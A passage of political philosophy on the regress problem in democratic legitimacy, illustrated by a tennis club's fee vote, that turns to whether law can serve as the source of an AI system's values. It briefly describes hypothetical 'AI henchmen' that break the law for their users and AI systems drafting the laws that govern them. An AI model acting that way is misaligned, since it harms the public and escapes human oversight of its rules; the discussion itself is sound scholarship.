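Estlund exempts his own theory because, he argues, there would be no authority at all without some basis beyond qualified objection. That explains why someone who believes in authority must think such a basis exists, but not why his theory should be that basis. He admits there is "no guarantee" that anyone can defend democracy's reliability beyond reasonable disagreement.

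If his theory succeeds, it rules out both coin flips and extra votes for graduates. It is less helpful in choosing between a simple majority and a two-thirds majority. A higher threshold blocks some bad changes and some good ones, so members need to know whether it is worse to allow a bad change or to block a good one, and that is partly a question of justice.

### Majority rule by default

The philosopher Gerald Gaus held that the state must justify coercing people but needn't justify leaving them alone. On this view, passing an unjustified law is worse than failing to pass a justified one, so legislation should require more than a simple majority.

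Ganghof (2012), in *Does Public Reason Require Supermajoritarian Democracy?*, argues against Gaus from another of Gaus's own principles, that any inequality in how a society makes laws needs a conclusive justification. Ganghof infers that people should begin with majority rule, because it treats voters and proposals equally. If they reasonably disagree about whether to depart from it, nobody has given a conclusive reason for departing, so majority rule should stay in place.

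He then argues that the case for a higher threshold is open to reasonable dispute. Suppose a legislature wants to cut a tax rate from 80% to 20%. A two-thirds rule, meant to guard against coercion, would make the cut harder because it protects existing laws however coercive they are. Gaus also accepted that people have to justify actions that harm others. If a badly run bank can harm millions of people, failing to regulate it may be as serious a mistake as regulating it too much.

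Ganghof's argument answers the seventeen more directly than any other. The twenty-three don't have to prove that simple majority is best. They only have to show that the reasons for protecting the old fee are open to reasonable dispute. The two kinds of equality he relies on separate the club's options like this:

| Procedure | Treats every member alike? | Treats the old and new fees alike? |
|---|---|---|
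| Simple majority | Yes | Yes, except in a tie |
| Two-thirds majority | Yes | No |
| Extra votes for accountants | No | Yes, except in a tie |
| Coin flip | Yes | Yes |

But a coin flip also satisfies the principle of equality, and Ganghof leaves open whether other fair procedures might be better than majority rule. He also allows exceptions, such as when the same minority would always lose. With three options, plurality, the runoff, pairwise comparison and the Borda count all treat voters and options equally, so equality alone doesn't determine which one to use.

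The argument also depends on what people should do when they can't agree. The seventeen might say that the terms on which members joined should stand until there is wide support for changing them. That would be Ganghof's kind of argument with a different default, and each side would ask the other for a conclusive reason. Ganghof doesn't claim that everyone must accept equality as the default, only that majority rule (or another neutral procedure) follows if they do. Gaus himself seems to have dropped that default in later work.

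Ganghof gives a reason to keep a principle of political equality. Without one, people could judge governments only by how well they protected basic rights. If Switzerland protected those rights before 1971, its all-male electorate would have been acceptable by that standard. This is a strong reason to want equality among voters, but the seventeen want it too, and deny only that proposals to change the terms must be as easy to pass as to defeat.

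### Representatives, or one elected ruler

The club's members can decide everything by vote, but a country needs representatives, and equality may not explain their role. In *A Dilemma for Proceduralist Theories of Democracy*, Flanagan imagines a bill on abortion or the treatment of animals that a narrow majority of citizens oppose. After long discussion with their constituents, a few legislators decide that the public interest requires them to vote for it, and it passes. Flanagan thinks they may have acted democratically. But they had more influence over the law than the citizens did, so if political equality means equal influence over laws, they violated it.

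A proceduralist could say that legislators must follow the public only when its opinion is settled. But Flanagan points out that proceduralists turned to procedures because people have serious, considered disagreements. If most opinions are provisional, there is less need to avoid judging laws by their substance.

Christiano's solution is that citizens choose a society's aims and legislators choose the means. Flanagan objects that whether to protect animals is a question about aims. He also imagines a legislator who wants to pay for something with a tax, when nearly everyone opposes the tax and would rather borrow. The legislator suggests deciding by coin toss. The tax is only a means, so a theory that limits political equality to aims can't explain why the coin toss would be undemocratic.

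Christiano also defends representation by allowing some inequality of power if even the least powerful have more than they would under equality. He argues that direct democracy uses specialised knowledge so poorly that everyone has more control over society through representatives. This is a good reason to have a legislature, but it doesn't show that legislators who overrule a settled majority increase that majority's control.

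If political equality instead means an equal final say over who decides, as the political scientist Robert Dahl sometimes suggested, citizens can authorise legislators to overrule them. But by the same reasoning, citizens could let one person make every law and hold regular elections to confirm or replace that person. Flanagan thinks most people would hesitate to call this democracy, though he accepts that a theory can survive a conflict with intuition.

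He concludes that a theory of democracy should value good decisions as well as equality. This would explain why conscientious legislators may sometimes overrule the public and why a single elected ruler is still objectionable. But people would then have to judge which decisions are good, and they disagree about that.

### Ruling out procedures and choosing one

Most political theorists would accept something like equal individual freedom, so democrats might agree at this higher level even if they disagree about particular institutions. Dufek (2018), in *Democracy as Intellectual Taste?*, argues that this agreement is too thin to be useful. People who want government to respond to citizens as closely as possible have a reason to prefer majority rule, while those who want the widest average support may prefer the Borda count. Those worried about unjustified laws may prefer a supermajority rule,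 and those worried about permanent minorities may prefer a veto. Others defend lotteries as the most equal method.

Dufek also rejects the idea that a "meta-consensus" could get theorists round their disagreements. He suggests that they look to public justification, which asks what can be justified to everyone. But Ganghof starts from that approach and argues that the principles it justifies are usually too vague to apply.

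A vague principle can still exclude some procedures, as equality excludes a hereditary ruler or an all-male electorate. Estlund's demand for good decisions would also exclude the coin flip, if it could be defended. Sometimes excluding some procedures is enough, because those that remain would all give the same result.

With 23 votes, the club has to choose between the acceptable rules. The seventeen can accept that everyone counts equally and still ask why a rule under which they lose should bind them when they would win under another acceptable rule. The twenty-three can answer with Ganghof's default, but only if the seventeen accept his starting point. Otherwise, the twenty-three need to justify following one acceptable rule without relying on the claim that it is the fairest.

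## Can an accepted practice stop the regress?

The twenty-three might answer that the club already has a rule. Suppose it has decided everything by simple majority for thirty years, nobody remembers who chose that rule, and the seventeen have won votes under it. Waldron lets people use the procedure they are stuck with, but only for practical reasons. A more ambitious reply is that a procedure can begin with no authority and gain some as people use it, accept it and correct its faults. If so, the regress can stop at a practice that no earlier procedure approved.

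### The founding paradox

Many people think that a political system is legitimate only if it is both democratic and constitutional. Zurn (2010), in *The Logic of Legitimacy*, examines the objection that no system could ever meet both conditions. He takes one version from Frank Michelman, a constitutional scholar who works in Rawls's tradition:

1. A constitution is legitimate only if the people approve it democratically.
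2. Their approval counts only if they give it under fair rules about who takes part, who sets the agenda and how to count votes.
3. Those rules are legitimate only if the people approved them democratically.
4. That earlier approval also needed fair rules, and so on.

Relying on individual consent instead of a vote doesn't stop the regress. The legal scholar Randy Barnett argued that when a state asks people to consent to its rule or leave, it is already claiming an authority over them that only their consent could give it. Zurn extends the point to founding conventions, where people would also need authority to tell each other to join or leave.

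This paradox is conceptual, so it would arise even if the founders were perfectly fair-minded. Zurn separates it from the empirical problem that some real founders made immoral bargains, broke the law, or were foreign occupiers. For example, Iraqis approved their constitution in a referendum in October 2005 under ratification rules that the American-led occupation had imposed.

### Nine states out of thirteen

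In 1787 the American states already had a constitution, the Articles of Confederation, and amending it required the consent of all thirteen. The delegates who met in Philadelphia that summer wrote a new constitution that would take effect once nine states had ratified it. New Hampshire became the ninth in June 1788. Rhode Island, which had sent no delegates, did not ratify until May 1790, more than a year after the new government began work, and then by only two votes.

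James Madison, one of the delegates, admitted that this departed from the Articles, but argued that unanimity would let one stubborn state defeat all the others, and that opponents of the constitution had not really pressed the objection. As Zurn points out, neither reply makes the procedure legal. The first is still a respectable argument about fairness, and the twenty-three say much the same about a two-thirds rule. But the votes of nine states under a nine-state rule gave a state that believed in unanimity no reason to change its mind.

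The US Constitution took effect once nine states ratified it, but only in the states that had done so, so they didn't bind the other four. Within each state, however, the majority bound everyone, including slaves, who had no vote. The Constitution gave slave states extra seats in the House of Representatives by counting three-fifths of their slaves as population, and it barred any amendment that would let Congress ban the import of slaves before 1808.

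If a constitution with an illegitimate origin can never produce legitimate decisions, then the amendments that abolished slavery and made former slaves citizens were illegitimate, since Americans adopted them under such a constitution. Zurn draws this conclusion to show what the reasoning implies. Hardly anyone would accept the conclusion, which is a good reason to doubt the reasoning.

### Agreement that grows over time

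Michelman tried to stop the regress by appealing to shared principles. In a passage that Zurn quotes, he writes that there are some ideas everyone is "just going to have to grow to accept, perhaps over generations". On this view, the regress stops at a political culture, which a country may acquire long after its founding. People will still disagree about how to apply the principles, and Michelman would leave those disputes to institutions that stay open to everyone's opinions, so that citizens could regard themselves as self-governing even when they lost.

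Michelman also raised the main objection to this. He doubted that people can fully identify a principle apart from its applications. If they can't agree whether free speech protects hate speech or spending on political advertisements, it is unclear whether they agree about free speech at all. The agreement needed to stop the regress might then be only an agreement on words. The tennis club is in this position, since its members all say that everyone counts equally but disagree about what that requires.

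He concluded that constitutional democracies are at best "sisyphean attempts" to approximate ideals that nobody can satisfy. Zurn thinks this conclusion contains the answer to the paradox, though it could be read as a reason for resignation.

### Threshold or ideal

Zurn argues that the paradox arises because people treat legitimacy like legal validity. A statute is either valid or not. It becomes valid on a particular day, and a lawyer can check by looking up how the legislature passed it. If legitimacy has a threshold of this kind, one illegitimate step makes everything that depends on it illegitimate too.

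He proposes that legitimacy is instead a regulative ideal, a standard that people can approach but never fully reach. He models this on moral autonomy, the ability to act on one's own best reasoning. Nobody becomes autonomous through a single act, and we judge a person's autonomy by degrees and over time.

Barnett's own theory of legitimacy shows why a threshold causes trouble. He thought a system is legitimate if its structure makes it likely to protect people's natural rights. But every court system sometimes convicts the innocent, so requiring perfect protection would make every government illegitimate. A lower threshold, such as allowing at most 5% of a year's convictions to be unjust, also has odd results. Zurn observes that one DNA test that cleared a prisoner could push the figure over the limit and immediately end citizens' duty to obey.

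If legitimacy comes in degrees, founders can start with provisional rules, use them to agree on better ones, and use those to include people whom the first rules left out. Each round can improve the next without being fully legitimate itself. Zurn claims only to have made the paradox harmless, not to have solved it. He seems right about the conceptual version, which depends on assuming that approval confers no legitimacy unless some earlier approval was flawless.

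The authority claim is harder to treat as a matter of degree. The seventeen have to decide whether to pay the new fee, and knowing that the club is fairly legitimate doesn't settle that. Someone must say how much legitimacy is enough, which brings back a threshold. It is plausible that duties to obey are stronger under more legitimate systems, so that a good system's laws bind people despite small injustices while a bad system's laws don't. But people who weigh the same system's faults differently will still disagree about whether they have to obey a particular law.

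### Learning from the founders' mistakes

A despot could say his government is approaching democracy too, from further away. To rule out this excuse, Zurn adds a requirement adapted from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who had answered Michelman directly. Habermas described a democratic constitution as a "tradition-building project". He thought a country could escape the founding paradox only if later generations could see its history as a "self-correcting learning process", in which they used the constitution's rights to correct earlier failures to respect those rights.

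Habermas also required later generations to see themselves as continuing what the founders began. Zurn thinks that this gives founders too much credit, and that it is unclear what has to stay the same. It could be the constitution's words, its list of rights or its framers' intentions. By 1800 Americans had national political parties, which the founders had tried to prevent. A citizen today might deny sharing any project with people who excluded so many others from politics. In some countries nobody meant to found a democracy. British colonial rulers did not intend to create one in India, but Indians developed one partly from what the British left behind.

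So Zurn judges a system by its past, present and likely future rather than by its founders' intentions. The system must have come closer to the ideals of constitutional democracy through its own capacity to learn, and its present institutions must give people reason to expect this to continue. Origins still matter, because a country can't start learning from just any set of institutions, but they matter for the process the founders started rather than for how they started it.

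If Waldron's Queen decreed a better electoral system and it worked well, Zurn could therefore say that her decree made the system no less legitimate. He allows that imposing a constitution may be wrong for other reasons, and that imposed systems are often illegitimate because they let a small elite keep oppressing everyone else. But people in a well-governed country may still have grounds to complain that nobody asked them, even if those grounds don't excuse them from obeying the law.

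### Repair and habituation

Time alone doesn't repair a rule that began badly. People stop objecting to a rule because they are persuaded, but also because they give up or because those who remember an alternative have died. To count as repair, a change should at least answer the complaint of the people the rule wronged and give them enough power to complain again if the change proves inadequate, but people can get used to a rule without either happening.

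Women's suffrage in Switzerland is a fairly clear case of repair. Only men could vote in the 1971 referendum, as in the one in 1959, but the 1971 vote removed this defect, and from then on women could help decide whatever remained in dispute. If the women's campaign had died out after 1959, Swiss politics might have been just as peaceful, but this would have been a case of habituation.

The end of American slavery is a harder case. Zurn thinks it can "straightforwardly" count as self-correcting learning, while insisting that this does not excuse slavery. That description seems too generous. In 1857 the Supreme Court decided in *Dred Scott* that black Americans could not be citizens, and it took a civil war to reverse the decision. Congress then refused to readmit most of the defeated states until they had ratified the Fourteenth Amendment, which made former slaves citizens, and scholars still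 disagree about whether that was a lawful way to amend the constitution. On Zurn's account, repair has to come from the system's own capacity to learn, but the abolition of slavery looks more like a second founding, with its own irregularities, than a self-correction of the original system.

A larger problem is that people need a standard to tell learning from decline. Zurn points out that almost all Americans now accept the 1954 ruling against racially segregated schools, which was very controversial at the time. But they still disagree about whether equal protection requires schools to take account of race or to ignore it. The two sides in *Callais* had the same disagreement about electoral districts. One side can see the *Callais* decision as correcting a mistake and the other can see it as a step backwards, even if both accept everything Zurn says about learning.

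He intends his test to work with different political ideals. Libertarians can use it to ask whether a country is getting better at protecting property, and radical democrats to ask whether it is getting better at including people. The test therefore shows how a practice could gain legitimacy under each ideal, but people with different ideals will disagree about which practices have gained it.

### Politics all the way down

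Zurn assumes from the start that a legitimate system must be democratic and constitutional, while Bellamy tries to assume less. In reply to Mac Amhlaigh's charge that the appeal to disagreement is self-defeating, Bellamy turns to Bernard Williams's realist approach to politics. Jubb explains in *Political Realism* that realists are especially interested in political order as a way of managing disagreement.

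Williams thought political philosophers should begin with what he called the first political question, how to secure "order, protection, safety, trust, and the conditions of cooperation". It comes first because it is the paramount question of politics, and people must keep answering it as circumstances change. Keeping order isn't enough for legitimacy. Under what Williams called the basic legitimation demand, rulers must also justify their power to each person subject to it, in a way that makes their rule acceptable. He thought that a group that simply terrorises another has no political relationship with it.

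Bellamy uses this to argue that people can have a legitimate procedure without first agreeing on a fair one. Even a system in which judges have the final say about rights depends on politics having first established a stable authority that people can live with. This is why he says that politics, and not disagreement, goes all the way down. In passages that Mac Amhlaigh quotes, Bellamy advises people to begin with the system they have, or with whatever they can put together if they have none, and to keep its procedures open to revision because they are always "building the ship at sea". Bellamy thinks elections and parliaments do this well, because they give people who disagree a regular way to argue and an equal say.

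The advice to keep revising works only if revision is easy enough. Goldoni (2014), in *Political Constitutionalism and the Question of Constitution-Making*, complains that theorists such as Waldron and Bellamy say nothing serious about how people make constitutions, because they think ordinary politics constantly remakes them. He thinks they exaggerate how well such a constitution adapts and overlook how ordinary politics can also entrench things. For example, a party that wins power under plurality voting has little reason to replace that system, even if no constitution protects it. Similarly, the seventeen in the tennis club have been free to propose a two-thirds rule for thirty years, but they needed 21 votes to pass it.

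### Minimal legitimacy

In a 2020 reply, Mac Amhlaigh accepts Williams's starting point but denies that it favours legislatures. Williams's demand is weak enough that some non-liberal states could meet it, and so could a state where judges overrule elected politicians. Mac Amhlaigh argues that Bellamy can use it to defend legislatures only by adding that justice requires an equal say for everyone, and that this is a moral claim people dispute. *What Makes a Political Theory Political* makes the related objection that Waldron idealises legitimacy in the way other philosophers idealise justice.

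Bellamy might reply that citizens whose laws a court strikes down suffer a "radical disadvantage", which Williams thought no acceptable system could impose. Mac Amhlaigh considers this reply but rejects it, because Williams was thinking of people with reason to fear coercion, torture, humiliation or death, and having a law struck down is not much like that.

Mac Amhlaigh instead offers a minimal theory of legitimacy, on which people should presume that a regime is legitimate if it provides goods such as security and welfare reasonably well and fairly, without violating basic moral principles. He judges the regime as a whole, so one doubtful institution doesn't defeat the presumption. He borrows the philosopher David Copp's comparison that being at sea in a leaky boat is better than having no boat. The crew may still mutiny if the captain is incompetent or unjust.

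The presumption protects whichever arrangement a country already has, whether it gives the final say to the legislature or to a court. It also lets each country use its own arrangement to settle disputes about that arrangement. Anyone who wants to replace an existing arrangement must show that the alternative would be fairer and would justify the moral drawbacks of the change. Mac Amhlaigh thinks this will be very difficult to show, because people disagree in good faith about which arrangement is fairer.

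This stops the regress more cleanly than anything else the twenty-three could say. Their club works, it has a rule, and the seventeen haven't shown that a different one would be fairer. But if the club had used a two-thirds rule for thirty years, the seventeen could have defended that rule with the same argument. The presumption also weakens when a practice is easy to change, as Mac Amhlaigh acknowledges, and a tennis club can change its voting rule in an evening. If members also disagree about which rule is fair, the only reason left to keep the existing rule is that it is already in place.

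The presumption also does not help when people disagree about what the existing practice is. In Virginia, both parties could have claimed to be defending the established rule for amending the constitution, because they disagreed only about what that rule required.

If Mac Amhlaigh is right, defenders of legislatures can still argue that legislatures are better, as long as they don't call every alternative illegitimate. Bellamy can therefore still make arguments like the one in *Defending the Political Constitution* (2026), which compares the British and American systems on both normative and empirical grounds.

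### Does acceptance justify anything?

"Acceptable" can mean two things in Williams's demand. If a system is acceptable when nobody could reasonably reject it, people can dispute whether it meets that standard, and the regress starts again. If it is acceptable when people actually accept it, the regress stops at a fact about what people will tolerate. That fact is enough for the settlement claim, but it doesn't explain why someone who stops tolerating the system would be doing wrong.

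Some philosophers think facts about behaviour can do more than this. *Normative Behaviourism* argues that we should judge political principles by how people respond to them in practice, not by how they look in theory. It grants that critics may plausibly worry that this ties people to the status quo, but replies that people should keep experimenting. If a principle keeps leading to riots wherever people try it, that is evidence against it. But the evidence matters because riots are bad, and whether they are worse than the injustice people are rioting about is a further moral question.

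Williams held that acceptance can't justify the power that produced it. Otherwise a government could gain authority by teaching children to admire it and jailing anyone who taught them differently. The condition is sensible but difficult to apply, because every government influences what its citizens believe, and nobody knows what they would have believed without that influence.

An autocrat might keep the streets safe, run good hospitals, rarely imprison anyone and explain her decisions, and most of her subjects might say they are content. On Williams's view her rule could be legitimate, and it could also pass Mac Amhlaigh's test if she respects basic moral principles. Bellamy would object that her subjects have no equal say, and Zurn that her country isn't becoming more democratic. But each can distinguish her rule from a democracy only by adding democratic ideals that she and her supporters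 reject. *Playing Kant at the Court of King Arthur* argues that realists and Rawls's followers both underestimate how hard it is to justify their own accounts of what is political. The autocrat shows why, because everyone can agree that terrorising people isn't politics, but excluding her requires a much more controversial idea of politics.

One argument against her relies less on democratic ideals. If legitimacy depends on acceptance, people need a way to find out whether they accept their government, and silence is poor evidence of acceptance where complaining is risky. It is better evidence when people can organise an opposition, remove their rulers and change the rules, and still choose to keep them. So even someone who cares nothing for equality has a reason to want free speech and elections. But this doesn't show that legislatures should prevail over courts, or simple majorities over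 two-thirds majorities. It also doesn't show that anyone will act on the evidence. Swiss women petitioned for the vote in 1929 and didn't get it in federal elections until 1971.

In the tennis club, thirty years of practice does give the twenty-three a better argument than they had before. If the seventeen accepted the benefits of votes they won under simple majority and never complained about the rule, it seems unfair of them to reject it the first time they lose something important. This is an argument from fairness, not just from habit. The seventeen could answer it by showing that they had always objected. The argument doesn't apply to the ten guests, because they have never won anything under the club's rule.

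## What does the regress mean for making a legal system the source of an AI's values?

Most people have no part in deciding how AI systems should behave, just as the tennis club's guests had no part in making the rules they live under. A company decides for its own system, and people who disagree about morality all have to deal with the result. Some researchers think companies should look to the law, because it already provides rules for people who disagree, and nobody at an AI company wrote it.

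This is an appeal to procedure, so the regress objection applies to it. It also requires a developer to choose a particular legal system as the source of an AI system's values, and no legislature or court has made that choice on behalf of everyone it affects.

### Following the law

In *Law Informs Code*, Nay (2022) proposed using law for alignment, the work of making AI systems behave as people want. He conceded that law reflects the history of political power in a society, but called it "the most democratic encapsulation of the attitudes, norms and values of the governed".

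*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) considers AI agents that could do anything a human expert can do on a computer. It argues that these agents should be loyal to whoever they work for but refuse to break the law for them. It calls agents without this limit "AI henchmen". Its greatest concern is their use in government, where human officials sometimes refuse illegal orders and henchmen would not. It proposes imposing legal duties on the agents themselves and having governments test agents for obedience to the law before using them.

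Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) propose in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that AI systems follow the legal rules that would apply to a human in the same position. For example, a system that writes advertisements would avoid fraudulent claims whether or not fraud law covers AI. They call law a "lower bound" that is necessary for safe and ethical AI but not sufficient.

The field is young and its members disagree. The Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) reports discussions among more than forty scholars but does not report a consensus.

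### A limit on conduct or a source of values

Law can limit what an AI system does for people. If a landlord may not forge a reference, she shouldn't be able to get a machine to forge it for her, because people are better off when machines don't commit fraud. Even a philosophical anarchist can want that, so this argument doesn't depend on the law's authority. The settlement claim is enough to support the argument.

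O'Keefe and colleagues also argue that law can be a source of values because it has a legitimacy that a company's own choices lack. They cite Google's Gemini, which in early 2024 produced racially diverse pictures of German soldiers from 1943. Critics accused Google of building its employees' politics into the system. O'Keefe and colleagues think law is less open to this complaint because in a republic it has "the greatest legitimacy of any single source or repository of values". Kolt and colleagues similarly say that the advantages of their approach "derive primarily from the public legitimacy of law".

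The regress directly threatens this second claim, because the claim relies on the procedure that produced the law. O'Keefe and colleagues cite two features of the American constitution as evidence that the law is legitimate. A new law needs the approval of bodies with different electorates, which in effect requires a supermajority, and judges can strike it down. But Waldron thinks judicial review makes a system less legitimate, and the twenty-three would say the same about a supermajority rule. Defending the law's legitimacy this way therefore means taking a side in the disputes about procedure that the law was supposed to help people avoid.

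However, they admit that the law's legitimacy is imperfect, and argue only that the law is more legitimate than values a developer picks. The regress alone can't refute this comparison, since the alternatives might have the same problem or a worse one.

Another difficulty is that, on Waldron's view, a majority's decision can bind people who still think it unjust. An AI system that took its values from the law couldn't treat a law as binding but unjust, because it would have no other standard for judging the law. It would depend on the claim that a majority's decision makes a law just, which Waldron rejects. Suppose the tennis club hands the treasurer's job to an AI system. The vote gives the club a reason to have the system charge the new fee, but no reason to have it tell members that the fee is fair.

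Law also doesn't cover most of what people value. Lying to a friend is legal in most places, for example, but no legislature has voted to endorse it. Kolt and colleagues accept that law contains only a small part of a community's values, which is why they call it a lower bound. A lower bound is much better suited to limiting an AI than to being the source of its values.

### One flat and three countries

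Even if law serves only as a limit on an AI's values, it has to be the law of a particular jurisdiction. Suppose a developer in one country builds an AI agent, and a letting firm in a second country offers it to landlords. A landlord in a third country uses it to choose a tenant for a flat there, and tells it to reject anyone with a criminal conviction.

The developer's country allows this, but the firm's country forbids it. In the landlord's country, a statute allows it, but the supreme court held that the statute violated a constitutional right to equal treatment. The legislature then passed an amendment to reverse the ruling, and voters approved it. Opponents say the amendment is void because the legislature voted on it too late, and no court has ruled on their claim yet.

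| Law that the agent follows | May it reject the applicants? |
|---|---|
| The developer's country | Yes |
| The firm's country | No |
| The landlord's country: the statute alone | Yes |
| The landlord's country: the constitution as the court read it | No |
| The landlord's country: the amended constitution | Yes, if the amendment is valid |

Kolt and colleagues list several places whose law might apply, including where the system operates, where its servers are, and where the developer, the deploying firm, the user and the people affected are. They suggest using the established rules for conflicts between legal systems to choose among them. For a flat, these rules would usually point to the country where it stands, which seems right. The answer would be less obvious if the landlord were hiring someone to work remotely from a fourth country. Each country has its own conflict rules, so the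 rules in her country might point to the worker's, whose rules might point back to hers. So someone first has to decide which country's conflict rules to use.

Even if everyone agrees that the agent should follow the law of the landlord's country, it still has to choose between the statute and the court's ruling. O'Keefe and colleagues consider having an agent predict how a court would decide, without counting the chance of bribing a judge or hiding evidence. American federal courts make a similar prediction when they apply state law that the state's courts haven't settled. But many legal questions that governments face never reach a court. And in the landlord's country, this method would leave the decision to the court that the amendment was meant to overrule.

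The dispute about the amendment resembles the one in Virginia, where four judges outvoted three. Before a ruling, a careful lawyer could only tell clients that the answer was uncertain. An agent asked to accept or reject applicants today must act on one version of the constitution or decline the task.

It is also unclear who should make these choices. Kolt and colleagues name legislators, courts, developers and users as candidates, and leave the question open. A developer could write the choices into its contract with the firm, and the firm could write them into its contract with the landlord. But the applicants, who stand to lose the flat, would not be party to either contract.

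The result of a vote on which country's law to use would depend on who may vote and how the votes are counted. Suppose the developer's country has 300 million adults, the firm's has 80 million and the landlord's has 20 million, and that everyone prefers their own country's law. One vote per person selects the developer's law, while one vote per country produces a three-way tie. If only people in the landlord's country may vote, they select their own law. The all-affected principle would include the applicants wherever they live, so the electorate would differ for each flat. A treaty would raise the question of which governments represent their people. There is currently no procedure for making this choice that all the affected people accept, and anyone who proposes one has to solve the boundary problem first.

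A developer might try to avoid choosing a legal system by having the agent obey every law that could apply and refuse whatever any of them forbids. This works well for murder, theft and fraud. Nearly every legal system prohibits them, so people can agree on what the agent should do without agreeing on whose law it follows. Much of what O'Keefe and colleagues want to prevent is also illegal almost everywhere. Where laws differ, the method works like a unanimity rule and gives each country a veto over what people elsewhere may do. It also fails when one country requires what another forbids, because the agent can't obey both.

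O'Keefe saw early on that someone would have to select the laws an AI follows. His post *Law-Following AI 1* defines law-following as obedience to "some defined set" of human-made rules, and he doesn't argue that AI systems should follow all laws. The 2025 article lists the choice of laws among its open questions. An agent that may jaywalk but not kill is plainly better than one that may do both. But whoever defines the set must also decide whether to include laws on protest, abortion and immigration, which is a political choice.

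### Using the law provisionally

Waldron thinks people can use a procedure without treating it as legitimate. Similarly, a developer could have its AI agents follow the law in force where they act without claiming that this law deserves to be followed.

This deference is provisional only if it follows lawful changes to the rules. Kolt and colleagues count this as one of law's advantages, because legislatures and courts would update an agent's rules through their ordinary work. If the firm's country repealed its ban on rejecting people with convictions, the agent would stop applying the ban there, even if everyone at the developer supported keeping it.

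When people dispute whether a change was lawful, the agent needs a default. If the default is to keep the old version until a court rules, it favours whoever benefits from that version, just as a two-thirds rule does. O'Keefe and colleagues quote *AI 2027*, a scenario about the near future of AI by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, which suggests that developers could train military systems either to follow their best reading of the law in an unclear constitutional crisis or to stay out of it and leave it to human soldiers.

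Sitting out is a good policy for the letting agent, which can hand the decision back to the landlord, but it isn't neutral in a crisis. If one side needs the army's help and the other only needs it to stay in its barracks, staying there decides the matter in the second side's favour.

Provisional use of the courts could also give some judges great power. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single trial judge might change how every law-following agent in the country reads a law. They suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the United States, citing the three-judge panels used in election cases as a precedent. A panel would reduce the influence of one judge's unusual views, but it could still split two to one, and people who object to its ruling would have the same complaints about judicial review as before.

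Agents that obey the law too reliably pose a further risk, because it is easier to treat a law as provisional when people can break it. The campaign for Swiss women's suffrage included occupations of buildings, some of them presumably illegal. If campaigners had depended on agents that refused to help with anything illegal, they would have found it harder to pressure an electorate that excluded them. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that legal systems probably need some disobedience to develop, and Kolt and colleagues worry about AI systems that never resist or contest the law.

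### Choosing only good legal systems

A developer could instead designate only legal systems that treat their members as equals. Christiano's standard of public equality would exclude autocracies, and Switzerland when only men could vote. But someone would have to judge harder cases, such as Switzerland in 1989, when women in Appenzell Innerrhoden still couldn't vote on cantonal matters, or an American state whose legislature draws districts to keep one party in power. It isn't obvious whether either qualifies. If the developer's employees decide, the AI's values depend on their political judgment, which the appeal to law was meant to prevent.

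Acceptable legal systems can also produce terrible laws. Kolt and colleagues say that a well-aligned AI system clearly would not comply with laws supporting genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They find other cases harder, such as a tax law that mainly harms a minority too weak to change it through democratic means. AI systems that choose which laws to follow may undermine the equal application of the law, but systems that follow every law may magnify the law's injustices.

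One response Kolt and colleagues consider is to fall back on the human rights in international law. This would help with genocide and slavery, but it wouldn't settle a dispute like the one in *Callais*, where both sides appealed to equal treatment. The people who apply the rights would also have to decide when a national law violates them, a power much like judicial review.

### Relying on accepted practice

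If legitimacy comes from accepted practice, the developer doesn't need to rank countries by how democratic they are. But an autocracy whose people are content with it could then count as legitimate, as it could under Mac Amhlaigh's minimal account. An agent that followed that country's laws might refuse to help a user publish criticism of the ruler.

Advocates of law-following AI don't claim that an autocrat's laws are legitimate. O'Keefe and colleagues limit their claim to republics, and Kolt and colleagues limit theirs to democracies under the rule of law. This leaves a developer without a legitimate source of values for users who live elsewhere. The developer could apply its own country's law to them, but an autocrat's subjects had no vote on that law either.

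People's acceptance of a law also depends on how officials enforce it. Kolt and colleagues point out that lawmakers usually expect only partial enforcement. People accept a speed limit partly because nobody expects a driver to obey it while rushing a sick child to hospital. Their acceptance doesn't show that they would accept cars that never exceed the limit. When machines start to apply a law perfectly, it loses some of the support it had when it was only partly enforced.

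One reason to choose a constitution that has lasted a long time is that agents built around it wouldn't need constant changes. But a self-stable rule may survive only because its opponents lack the votes to remove it, and the choice of a legal system as the source of an AI's values could survive for similar reasons. Once banks, hospitals and government offices depend on agents that follow one country's law, switching to another country's law will be expensive, whatever people think of the original choice.

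AI systems may also help keep the law stable. Kolt and colleagues note that people already use them to draft legislation and interpret legal texts. If such systems shape the laws that later govern them, they will in effect be writing their own rules without any authority to do so. This is the circularity problem again, except that nobody has proposed giving these systems a vote. Kolt and colleagues suggest limiting their role in lawmaking and leaving important legal decisions to humans.

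### Asking people directly

A developer might skip the law and ask people what an AI system should do. Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risks, argues that this doesn't spare the developer from making ethical choices. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2020), he identifies three decisions:

- Standing: whose views count.
- Measurement: how to find out what those views are.
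- Aggregation: how to combine them.

He uses self-driving cars as an example of standing. A car that learns from its passengers will tend to drive fast, because they want to arrive early, while everyone else has to live with the pollution. In a study he cites, energy use per mile varied by 13% depending on how the car was programmed. People outside the car have as much reason to want a say as the Danes who lived near Barsebäck.

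Baum adds that about a quarter of the world's people are under 15, and that a survey of everyone alive would still leave out future generations. He also considers whether to exclude violent psychopaths. That would require defining "psychopath", and ideas about mental illness have changed greatly over time.

Baum says the developer can't leave it to the AI system to work out who should count, because the system would use whatever method its designers gave it. He compares this to the question of "who gets to vote on who gets to vote". His argument also applies to coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal in which a very powerful AI system would work out what people would want if they were as intelligent as the system, because the designers would still have to say which people to include.

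Measurement and aggregation raise problems that voting theorists study. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Vincent Conitzer and colleagues recommend applying that work to AI. Companies often train a chatbot by asking people to compare its answers. If the 21 voters were comparing three answers, a company that counted only first choices would train the chatbot to give answer A, and one that used the Borda count would train it to give answer C. Social choice theory can show the company what each method does, but the company can't use it to choose between them without some view of what matters. Gabriel concludes in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) that social choice seems unable to settle the deeper questions about standing, measurement and aggregation.

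Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) similarly argue in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* that combining people's views still requires moral commitments but moves them somewhere else, often where they are hard to see.

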